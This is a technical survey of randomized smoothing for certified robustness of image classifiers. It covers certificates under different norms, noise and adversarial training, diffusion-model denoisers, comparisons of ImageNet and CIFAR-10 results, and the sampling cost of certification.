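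This shape is a ball for the l2 norm and a cube for the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. These shapes appear in physics as Wulff crystals, the forms that minimise a crystal's surface energy. Yang and colleagues extended the result from uniform noise to distributions whose density is constant on surfaces of the same shape, but they proved this extension only for pictures on which the top label barely has a majority.

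The l1 radius is R = F⁻¹(pA) when the noise on each pixel value is independent and follows a symmetric distribution with a log-concave density, such as the uniform, Gaussian or Laplace distribution. Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise on one pixel value. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the radius is 0.69 for uniform noise, 0.64 for Gaussian noise and 0.57 for Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails. At pA = 0.99 the order is reversed, with 0.85 for uniform, 1.16 for Gaussian and 1.38 for Laplace noise, because uniform noise has no tails and its radius can't exceed half the width of the distribution.

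In practice, uniform noise did best for the l1 norm. Yang and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius. On ImageNet at an l1 radius of 1, they certified 49 percent of images with uniform noise and 40 percent with Laplace noise. For the l2 norm, they tried several other spherically symmetric distributions, and none beat the Gaussian.

The l0 norm counts how many pixels the attacker changes and puts no limit on the size of each change. Added noise helps little, because the attacker can always change a pixel by more than the noise does. Certificates for this norm, such as those Levine and Feizi published in 2019, need a different kind of randomness. One option is to hide most of the picture. Suppose the base classifier sees a random 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. If the attacker changes 25 pixels, the chance that the classifier sees any of them is about 39.6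 percent. When it sees none of them, its answer cannot change. A label with 90 percent of the votes therefore keeps at least 50.4 percent, and the prediction stays the same.

### Why the l-infinity norm goes badly

An l2 certificate also covers some l-infinity changes. If each of d values changes by s, the l2 norm of the change is s√d, so an l2 ball of radius R contains the l-infinity ball of radius R/√d and none larger. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, √d is about 388. An l2 radius of 1 therefore covers changes of up to 0.66/255 in every value, less than one brightness step in an 8-bit file. Covering one step requires a radius of 1.52, and covering eight, a common test, requires 12.2. With pA = 0.9, a radius of 12.2 would require noise with σ = 9.5, more than nine times the range from black to white.

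The same conversion weakens the guarantee much less on small pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an l2 radius of 0.43 covers a change of two brightness steps in every value. Cohen and colleagues certified 43 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5, slightly more than the 40 percent that Dathathri and colleagues certified against two-step changes using semidefinite programming.

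Cohen and colleagues had hoped that some other noise would certify robustness in the l-infinity norm as Gaussian noise does in l2. Three papers in 2020 showed that this is unlikely to work. They cover all the lp norms with p > 2, which measure a change by the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the absolute pixel changes. The l-infinity norm is the limit as p grows.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise that certifies an ℓp radius r for every base classifier must have a variance of at least the order of d^(1−2/p)·r² on 99 percent of the pixels. For ℓ∞, the required standard deviation therefore grows as r√d, as it does for the Gaussian. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually obscures the image as d increases.

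Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a large class of distributions that treat every pixel value independently, the largest certifiable lp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2−1/p), where d is the number of pixel values. For l-infinity, this rate is 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves it, but the radius for uniform noise shrinks as 1/d, because shifting all d values at once reduces the overlap between the original and shifted noise cubes d times over. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and pA = 0.9 on a 224-by-224 image, Gaussian noise certifies an l-infinity radius of 0.42/255, and uniform noise certifies a radius about 280 times smaller.

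Yang and colleagues prove the most general result, which covers every smoothing scheme, including those that use different noise for different pictures. They require two things of a useful scheme. First, a label with a clear majority at x must keep its majority everywhere within some radius of x. Second, for any two pictures at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier must be able to tell their noisy versions apart, since otherwise smoothing has erased the difference between them. They treat smoothing as a map from pictures to probability distributions. A classical theorem about normed spaces implies that any such map must distort l-infinity distances by a factor of at least order √d. The radius is therefore at most of order 1/√d for l-infinity, and at most a constant for l1 and l2.

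The second requirement is stronger than Yang and colleagues suggest when they call it very mild. Under the l-infinity norm, changing a single pixel value from 0 to 1 already moves a picture by a distance of 1, and no one needs a classifier that can detect such a change. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a scheme that adds very heavy noise to pictures whose content is spread over many pixels.

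It also applies only to certificates that use nothing but the label probabilities. Semidefinite relaxation and bound propagation use the network's weights, so they can certify l-infinity changes if the network is small enough. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proposed a smoothing certificate that uses more statistics of the base classifier's output, but according to Yang and colleagues it takes about 100 times as long to compute.

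### Does a larger picture make the certificate weaker?

The formula for R doesn't contain d, so at the same σ and pA a small image and a large one have the same l2 radius. That radius gives weaker protection on the large image, because it covers a smaller change per pixel when the attacker spreads the change over the whole image. Cohen and colleagues argue that large images tolerate more noise, so σ can be larger. For example, with noise at σ = 0.5, an ImageNet photograph of a hummingbird is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56.

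When an image's height and width double, smoothing can certify twice the l2 radius but only the same l-infinity radius. Suppose a smoothed classifier works on the small image with noise level σ. The large image can take noise level 2σ if a new base classifier first averages each 2×2 block of pixels and then applies the old one. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the old classifier receives the same noise as before. The label probabilities therefore stay the same, and the certified l2 radius R doubles with the noise level. Since √d also doubles, where d is the number of input values, the l-infinity radius R/√d is unchanged.

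This shows that higher resolution alone does not have to weaken the certificate, if the extra pixels repeat the content of the smaller image. Real classifiers seem to gain less from the extra pixels than they could in theory. Yang and colleagues found that the l1 radii with useful certified accuracy were of the same order of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

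Claims of a "curse of dimensionality" for the l2 norm need some care for the same reason. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin. It limits the l2 radius to 5/√d times the length below which roughly a fraction pA of the noise vectors fall. Gaussian noise typically has length σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in any high dimension. The factor 1/√d forces the radius to shrink as images grow only if the total length of the noise must stay fixed.

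If the extra dimensions contain little of use to the classifier, the defender can remove them. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that omits the features that vary least across the data. Changes along the removed directions cannot affect the prediction, so the certified region is unbounded in those directions and is no longer a ball.

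### What the valid pixel range adds

Gaussian noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1, outside the range of valid images. An attacker's image must stay within that range, so only the valid images in the certified ball matter. But taking this constraint into account does little to enlarge the certified radius.

A defender who wants to keep the noisy copies valid can clip them, setting every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. Clipping followed by f is itself a base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Alternatively, the defender can use only noise that stays within the range, but the original proof doesn't cover the resulting noise distribution. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) proves that the radius formula still holds if the set of permitted noisy inputs is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains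 the straight line between any two of its points. The valid pixel range is a box, which is convex, so the defender can calculate pA from the valid copies alone and use the usual formula. The radius increases only if f labels those copies more consistently than the full set.

The formula can give a false certificate for other filters. Some systems discard the noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, and the remaining set is usually not convex. Khilji and colleagues describe a filter that discards nine copies out of ten. A label that wins 90 percent of the remaining votes accounts for only 9 percent of all the noisy copies. The Gaussian argument limits how much that 9 percent share can change, but it does not limit changes in the label's share of the remaining votes.

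A one-dimensional example shows the error. Let σ = 1, and suppose the filter keeps only values below −1, which get label 0, and values above 1, which get label 1. At x = −0.1, label 0 has 57.6 percent of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the two labels tie at x = 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. Label 0 then has 18.4 percent of all copies and label 1 has 13.6 percent, and the general formula gives a radius of 0.1, the actual distance to the tie. Khilji and colleagues also examined AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter, and found label changes inside radii computed from the remaining votes alone.

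Counting the discarded copies always gives a valid certificate, but sometimes a very small one. If the defender can prove that the filtered noise is no more spread out than the original, the divergence argument of Li and colleagues applies directly to the remaining votes. In one example with two separate bands of permitted values, the nearest label change is 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies certifies a radius of 0.041, and a divergence bound certifies 0.095. With a filter of this kind on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 classes, the divergence bound also certified more images, without any extra runs of the network.

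## How accurate are smoothed classifiers at a given radius?

The radius formula holds for every base classifier, but the radius is large only when the base classifier gives nearly all the noisy copies the same label. Certified accuracy therefore depends on how well the base classifier recognises noisy pictures. Since 2019, researchers have mostly kept Cohen and colleagues' certificate and looked for a better base classifier.

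### Training on noisy pictures

A network trained only on clean images is a poor base classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed such a network, a 50-layer ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The smoothed classifier labelled 12 percent of unattacked images correctly, and its certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 was 4 percent. With a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unattacked images was 10 percent, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, found that accuracy fell similarly on both datasets.

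According to Cohen and colleagues, Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost never leaves an image close to the original, so noisy and natural images hardly overlap. A network trained only on natural images therefore need not learn to label noisy ones. Following Lecuyer and colleagues, they added Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ as in the certificate, and kept the labels.

The experiment tested ResNet-50 classifiers on 500 ImageNet pictures, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. The table gives the certified accuracy in percent for each noise level.

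| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy near the original picture. The zeros come from the sampling. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that that label's true share is at least 99.993 percent, with a 0.001 chance of error. This limits the radius to about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5.

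Cohen and colleagues summarise these results by taking the best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy is then 49, 37, 19 and 12 percent at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and they list the corresponding clean accuracies as 67, 57, 57 and 44 percent. The 57 percent at radius 2 looks like a mistake, because it is the clean accuracy of the classifier with σ = 0.5, which cannot certify a radius of 2. The 19 percent certified accuracy comes from the classifier with σ = 1, whose clean accuracy is 44 percent.

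The summary combines three classifiers, and a defender has to choose one. With σ = 1, the defender can certify 12 percent of pictures at radius 3, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 falls from 49 to 38 percent and clean accuracy falls from 67 to 44 percent.

On CIFAR-10, noise training gave a certified accuracy of 43 percent at radius 0.5 and 22 percent at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with a method by Wong and colleagues that trains a network together with a conservative proof. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to the other method's training, which typically sets many of a network's weights to zero.

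### Training against attacks on the smoothed classifier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues combined noise training with adversarial training. They attacked the smoothed classifier during training because ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably weaker certificates.

Votes are hard to attack directly because they change in jumps and have no useful gradient. Salman and colleagues therefore replaced each vote with the network's confidence in the right label, F, which lies between 0 and 1. Their attack looks for the change δ, within a set l2 distance, that maximises

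−log E[F(x + δ + ε)],

where E is the average over the noise ε. Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar attack that maximised E[−log F(x + δ + ε)] and found it ineffective.

It matters whether an attack averages over the noise before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose the network's confidence in the right label is 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. If the attacker lowers the second to 0.000001, the average of −log F rises from 3.5 to 7.0, but the average confidence stays at about 0.45, so the smoothed classifier is no closer to making a mistake. Such a change barely raises the objective that the attack of Salman and colleagues maximizes, so their attack has to lower confidence over the noise as a whole.

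For each training picture, the training method draws one to eight noise vectors and uses them to estimate the gradient over a few attack steps. It then adds the same noise vectors to the attacked picture and trains the network to label the results correctly. Certification is unchanged, so the certificates remain valid even if the attack is weak and training helps less.

On ImageNet, they kept the ResNet-50 and most of the training settings of Cohen and colleagues. Certified accuracy rose from 49 to 56 percent at radius 0.5, from 37 to 43 percent at radius 1 and from 19 to 27 percent at radius 2, while clean accuracy fell by two to four points. They chose the best of 24 models for each radius using the same 500 images on which they report results, which slightly inflates the figures. But accuracy improved at every radius, and the gain was larger on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy rose from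 43 to 58 percent at radius 0.5 and from 22 to 38 percent at radius 1. Adding ImageNet pre-training or unlabelled images raised the CIFAR-10 results to as much as 63 and 40 percent.

Salman and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. Those classifiers' accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of the new classifiers. The new training therefore made the classifiers more robust as well as easier to certify.

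Allowing larger attacks during training has a trade-off similar to that of raising σ. In one series of CIFAR-10 models with σ = 0.5, raising the maximum attack size from 0.25 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 64 to 47 percent but raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 from 15 to 26 percent.

The method also improved l-infinity certificates on small images. Its best model certified 68.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to two brightness steps, with 86.2 percent clean accuracy. The best deterministic result listed for comparison is 63.6 percent, from an ensemble of networks by Wong and Kolter.

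### Removing the noise first

Noise training requires a new classifier for each σ. To certify an existing classifier without changing it, Salman, Sun and colleagues put a denoiser in front of it. A denoiser is a network that takes a noisy picture and estimates the clean one. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the certificate still applies. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, because the certificate already covers the attacker's change.

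"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" compares two objectives for training the denoiser. One is the usual mean squared error between the denoised picture and the clean one. The other, the stability objective, penalises the denoiser when the classifier's output on the denoised picture differs from the label it gives the clean picture. The gradient passes through the classifier during this training, but the classifier's weights stay fixed. On CIFAR-10, denoisers trained with the stability objective gave better certificates, since small errors that barely affect the mean squared error can still change a label.

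The stability objective requires access to the classifier's weights, which customers of a commercial image-labelling service don't have. Salman, Sun and colleagues therefore also trained denoisers using substitute classifiers, and found that the denoisers worked with other classifiers too. They used such denoisers to certify predictions from four commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's.

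On ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4 percent to 33 percent with access to the classifier's weights, and to 31 percent without it. At radius 1, certified accuracy was 14 percent with access and 12 percent without. In the same comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with noise reached 52 percent at radius 0.5 and 39 percent at radius 1, so certified accuracy was still much lower when the classifier was left unchanged.

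### Diffusion models as denoisers

Much of that gap came from the denoisers. Diffusion models, which people mostly use to generate pictures, are far better ones. To train such a model, developers mix a clean picture x with standard Gaussian noise z,

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · z,

where the constant α_t falls as the time step t rises, so later steps contain more noise. The model learns to recover x from x_t. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing diffusion models for denoised smoothing without any further training.

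Carlini and colleagues' method finds the time step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², so that the proportion of noise matches the smoothing noise. It multiplies the noisy copy by √α_t, runs the diffusion model once, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Generating a picture usually takes hundreds of steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of new noise. The team found that classifiers were more accurate after a single step, which also takes much less computation. They think this is because the first step already has all the available information about the original picture, and the new noise in later steps can only destroy some of it.

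One smoothed ImageNet classifier combines a diffusion model of 552 million weights with BEiT large, a classifier of 305 million weights that labels 88.6 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 71.1 percent, 14 points above the best earlier result. At radius 3 it was 13.1 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for the best earlier method.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced part of the weakness at large radii to the denoiser's errors. The diffusion model works by estimating the noise z, and if its estimate is ẑ, the denoised picture is

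x + σ(z − ẑ).

The same mistake in the estimate thus does more damage at a higher σ, and the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned a classifier on pictures that were denoised after random noise was added. To find harder cases, Hedayatnia and colleagues start from random noise, move it one gradient step in the direction that raises the classifier's error after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting picture. They leave the diffusion model unchanged.

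The next table compares the ImageNet results, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Base classifier | Pictures tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50, noise training | 500 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50, attacks on the smoothed classifier | 500 | 56 (65) | 43 (54) | 27 (40) | 20 (40) |
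| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | diffusion model and unchanged BEiT large | 1,000 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | diffusion model and fine-tuned BEiT-v2 base | 100 | 74 (79) | 64 (79) | 40 (68) | 29 (68) |

### How much of the progress comes from the method?

The systems in this table differ in more than their method. The two later ones use far larger networks, and their classifiers had extra training data. They also use only 10,000 noisy copies per picture, compared with 100,000 for Cohen and colleagues. The smaller sample matters most at large radii. To certify a radius of 3 with σ = 1, at most 3 of 10,000 copies may get another label, compared with about 100 of 100,000, a share more than three times as large. The smaller sample may therefore explain some of the shortfall of Carlini and colleagues at radius 3.

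The comparison within the study by Hedayatnia and colleagues is fairer, because the denoiser, the classifier and the number of noisy copies stay the same. At radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the unchanged classifier had certified accuracies of 62, 54, 30 and 13 percent. Fine-tuning with random noise raised these to 68, 59, 39 and 22 percent, and the search for harder noise raised them to 74, 64, 40 and 29 percent. The order is the same at every radius, which suggests that the improvement is real. Its size is uncertain because the study used only 100 pictures. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 74 percent result is about 65 to 82 percent, so that result doesn't establish a lead over the 71.1 percent that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 pictures.

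Hedayatnia and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 using the same classifier architecture, a ResNet-110. Placing a diffusion model in front of an unchanged classifier gave a certified accuracy of 45 percent at radius 0.5 and 23 percent at radius 1, almost the same as the 43 and 22 percent from noise training in 2019. This suggests that much of the advance in 2022 came from larger classifiers and their training data. At the same radii, fine-tuning with random noise gave 57 and 43 percent, and their own method gave 63 and 47 percent.

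Even these figures depend on who runs the experiment. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) also reports results for the diffusion method with an unchanged ResNet-110, but its figures are 50 percent at radius 0.5 and 31 percent at radius 1. Those are five and eight points higher than Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

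No method is best at every radius on CIFAR-10. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5 percent of the full test set at radius 0.5, but only 35.5 percent at radius 1, using a fine-tuned vision transformer with 87 million weights that was pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified a smaller share than Carlini's team at radius 0.5 and a larger share at radius 1, though they tested only 500 images. The 2019 training method of Salman and colleagues, with extra data, is still competitive, with 63 percent certified at radius 0.5 and 40 percent at radius 1.

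Two papers from 2026 report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, but their figures don't belong in this comparison. Lin and colleagues avoid training with noise and most of the sampling by treating part of the network as linear near the image. This gives an approximate distribution of the network's output under noise, from which they draw samples. Their confidence bound accounts for the randomness of drawing from this approximation, but the theorem requires a bound on how the network labels actual noisy copies of the image. The linear approximation is also most accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise.

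*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) aims to narrow the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. It reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 36.5 percent at radius 1 and 8.5 percent at radius 2, both with σ = 0.25. At this noise level, the usual certificate cannot reach either radius with 100,000 noisy copies of an image, and it would need about 10^16 to reach radius 2.

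They also derive a certificate from how far the network can stretch distances between inputs. They argue that each block can at most double a distance, and claim the same limit for any stack of blocks. But two such blocks can multiply a distance by four, and ten by 1,024. Their formula sets the radius to a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, while the same reasoning for ten blocks would support only 1/2,048 of the gap. Without a tighter bound on the whole network, these figures are not certified accuracies.

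### What the noise hides

Some of the remaining loss occurs because the noise hides details. For example, six bird species might look identical in a certain pose except for small markings, with any two of the six pictures an l2 distance of 1 apart. At σ = 0.25, the best possible classifier would label at least 88 percent of noisy copies correctly, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.3. At σ = 1, it would label only about 35 percent correctly. The right species would still get the most votes, but the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues requires more than half, so it would certify nothing.

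A better denoiser cannot recover these details, because its only input is the noisy copy. When several clean pictures could have produced that copy, the single-step estimate is close to their average, which may not resemble any of them. A denoiser that outputs one of them instead may output the wrong one. Carlini and colleagues saw their denoiser produce content that was not in the original picture, which they called hallucination.

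Pictures also differ in how much noise they tolerate. A large object against a plain background may still be recognisable at σ = 1, while a picture that depends on fine texture may be recognisable only if σ is as low as 0.25. A single noise level is therefore too high for some pictures and lower than necessary for others.

### Varying the noise from picture to picture

Choosing σ separately for each picture, the obvious remedy, can make the radius computed at x wrong. The proof compares noisy copies of x with noisy copies of the attacked picture x' and assumes the same σ for both. If σ depends on the picture, the attacker's change may alter it.

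In high dimensions, a one percent change in σ can make a certificate false. For a 224-by-224 colour picture and σ = 0.5, the length of the noise vector is almost always within about one unit of 194. At σ = 0.505, it is almost always within about one unit of 196. A base classifier could return A for every input within distance 195 of x and B for every input further away. At x, about 99.8 percent of noisy copies would then get label A, so the formula would give a radius of about 1.4. But if the rule for choosing σ gives 0.505 at a nearby x', about 99.5 percent of the copies there would get label B, so the certificate at x would be false however close x' is to x.

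The certificate remains valid if σ is provably constant throughout the certified region. For example, a defender could divide the space of images into fixed regions, use one σ in each, and never certify a radius that crosses a boundary. Alternatively, the defender could certify the choice of σ itself. If that choice cannot change within distance R₁ of x, and the classifier with the chosen σ has a certified radius of R₂, the combined system's certified radius is the smaller of the two.

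It is also possible to adapt to the picture without ever looking at it directly. Suppose the defender first looks at a copy with noise level σ₁ and then at a second copy with independent noise of level σ₂. Together, the two copies reveal as much as a single copy with noise level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

Two noisy copies of an image, each with noise of about 0.71, are thus equivalent to one with noise of 0.5. The defender may use the first copy to decide how to process the second, because that decision depends on the image only through the first copy, whose noise the certificate already takes into account. The differential privacy results that justify this also allow the noise levels to depend on earlier copies, as long as the total privacy loss stays within a limit fixed in advance.

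*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this idea to diffusion models. It treats guided denoising as a series of noisy observations of the image and stops using the image once the limit is reached. In ImageNet tests with the same diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used, the extra denoising steps made the outcome more random, which lowered clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one reduced the randomness and raised certified accuracy, but lowered clean accuracy further.

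## What does a smoothing certificate cost to compute?

The defender estimates pA, the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, by running the network on many such copies. Each run on one image is called a forward pass, and these passes take up nearly all of the computing time. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) reports that turning the finished vote counts into a radius takes less than 0.1 seconds, which is less time than 100 forward passes take.

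### CERTIFY and PREDICT

Cohen and colleagues published two sampling algorithms. CERTIFY returns a label with a radius, and PREDICT returns only a label. With the settings they used in most experiments, CERTIFY works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed label.
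3. Compute a lower bound on that label's true share, using a method that gives too high a bound with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no label.

The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). If the guessed label gets k of n votes, the bound is the true share at which the chance of k or more votes is exactly α. With any lower share, that many votes would be even less likely. For example, 900 votes out of 1,000 give a lower bound of about 0.867 and a radius of 1.11σ. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 1.26σ. Even unlimited copies would add little, since the radius for a true share of 0.9 is 1.28σ.

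Step 2 uses new copies because choosing a label and measuring its lead on the same votes can overstate that lead. Suppose two labels are exactly tied. The lower bound wrongly exceeds one half in at most 0.1 percent of runs for a label chosen in advance, but in up to 0.2 percent for whichever label comes out ahead, because either label can lead by chance. A wrong guess in step 1 usually leads to abstention, since the guessed label then fails to get a majority in step 2.

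PREDICT takes much less computation than certification. It counts the votes for the two most frequent labels and tests whether two equally likely labels could plausibly have produced a gap that large. If the test rules this out at level α, PREDICT returns the leading label; otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a label other than the smoothed classifier's true choice is at most α. At α = 0.001, with 100 votes shared between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes. With 10,000 votes, it needs about 51.7 percent.

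On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and labelled 65 percent correctly.

CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also reports about 15 seconds for CIFAR-10. At 110 seconds each, the 500 ImageNet pictures that Cohen and colleagues certified would take about 15 hours, and the full validation set of 50,000 about 64 days.

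Faster hardware has reduced certification time less than one might expect, partly because researchers now certify larger networks. Lin and colleagues took 9.8 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture with a 110-layer network and 123.5 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture with a vision transformer, both on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture with a compact network took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer. The copies are independent, so many processors can share the work, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

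A defender who only wants to measure a model's robustness can run CERTIFY once on a test set and then use PREDICT for incoming pictures. If a clean picture has a certificate and the attacker's change stays within its radius, PREDICT gives a different label with probability at most 0.001, though the attacker may be able to force it to abstain. A system that has to know whether each incoming picture has a certificate must run CERTIFY, the slower algorithm, on every one.

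### Why large radii are expensive

Even the best possible vote limits the radius. If a label's true share is p, the chance that all n copies get that label is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound for a unanimous vote, p = α^(1/n), so the largest radius that n copies can certify is

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table shows this limit for α = 0.001 and the time per ImageNet image at the 2019 speed of about 1.1 milliseconds per forward pass.

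| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.1 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 110 seconds |
| 218,000 | 0.999968 | 4σ | 4 minutes |
| 24 million | 0.9999997 | 5σ | 7.4 hours |

Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, but their formula gives 218,000.

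The number of copies needed rises steeply with the radius because the normal distribution has thin tails. To show that the other labels together have a share below q, the defender needs about 6.9/q copies that all agree, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α. At a radius of r, q is the probability that a normal variable exceeds r/σ, which falls slightly faster than exp(−r²/2σ²) as r grows. Going from 3σ to 4σ therefore multiplies the number of copies by about 43, and going from 4σ to 5σ multiplies it by about another 110.

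Extra confidence takes far less computation. Reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of noisy copies needed for a given radius. With 100,000 copies, the same reduction lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) shows this limit in experiments on CIFAR-10 that compare certificates from 100 and 100,000 copies. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a largest possible radius of just over 0.75 for 100 copies. Certified accuracy at radius 0.75 was 15.3 percent with 100 copies and 32.4 percent with 100,000. At radius 1, it was zero with 100 copies and 21.9 percent with 100,000.

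A defender can also reach a larger radius by adding more noise, but this lowers clean accuracy. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 1 is 4σ and requires 218,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label. At σ = 0.5, the same radius is 2σ and requires about 300.

### Counting the denoiser

A diffusion denoiser adds computation for every copy, because each one passes through the denoiser and then the classifier. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per picture, which requires 20,000 forward passes, and 100,000 copies would require 200,000. Each pass also takes more computation than in 2019, since their denoiser and classifier together have 857 million weights, more than thirty times as many as a ResNet-50.

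Denoising in a single step keeps the count down. With 200 steps per copy, 10,000 copies would take about two million forward passes.

### Using fewer copies

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) described the large amount of computation that sampling requires as a problem researchers had barely begun to study. Several methods now address this problem, but some provide only part of the original guarantee. Lin and colleagues measured the times below, which are per image at σ = 0.5, but did not time the last method.

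| Method | CIFAR-10 (seconds) | ImageNet (seconds) | Guarantee for each picture? | Free of assumptions about the classifier? | Valid at the stated confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies for every picture | 9.8 | 123.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the number of copies for each picture | 6.6 | 109.9 | Yes | Yes | Only with new copies for the final bound |
| Stop when the answer is clear | 1.2 | 24.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
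| Predict the votes with a second network | 0.4 | 6.2 | No proof | No, relies on the second network | No |
| Approximate the votes mathematically | 0.7 | 10.8 | No proof | No, relies on a linear approximation | No |
| Approve from one noisy copy | – | – | No, only on average | Yes, but assumes that future pictures resemble past ones | Yes, for the average |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, choose the number of copies separately for each picture. Extra copies add little to the radius when the vote is fairly close and much more when it is nearly unanimous. They use a small pilot sample to get a rough range for pA, then look up the smallest number of copies that keeps the expected loss of radius, compared with using 100,000 copies, below a chosen limit. In one example, a picture with pA = 0.51 gets 35,000 copies and one with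 pA = 0.99 gets 65,000, where a uniform scheme would give each 50,000.

On an ImageNet model with σ = 1, this reduced the total certification time from 962 to 250 minutes, with the loss of radius limited to 0.05. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 for a uniform reduction that took the same time. With other networks and σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues found that the ImageNet time fell by only 11 percent, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 45.4 to 41.0 percent.

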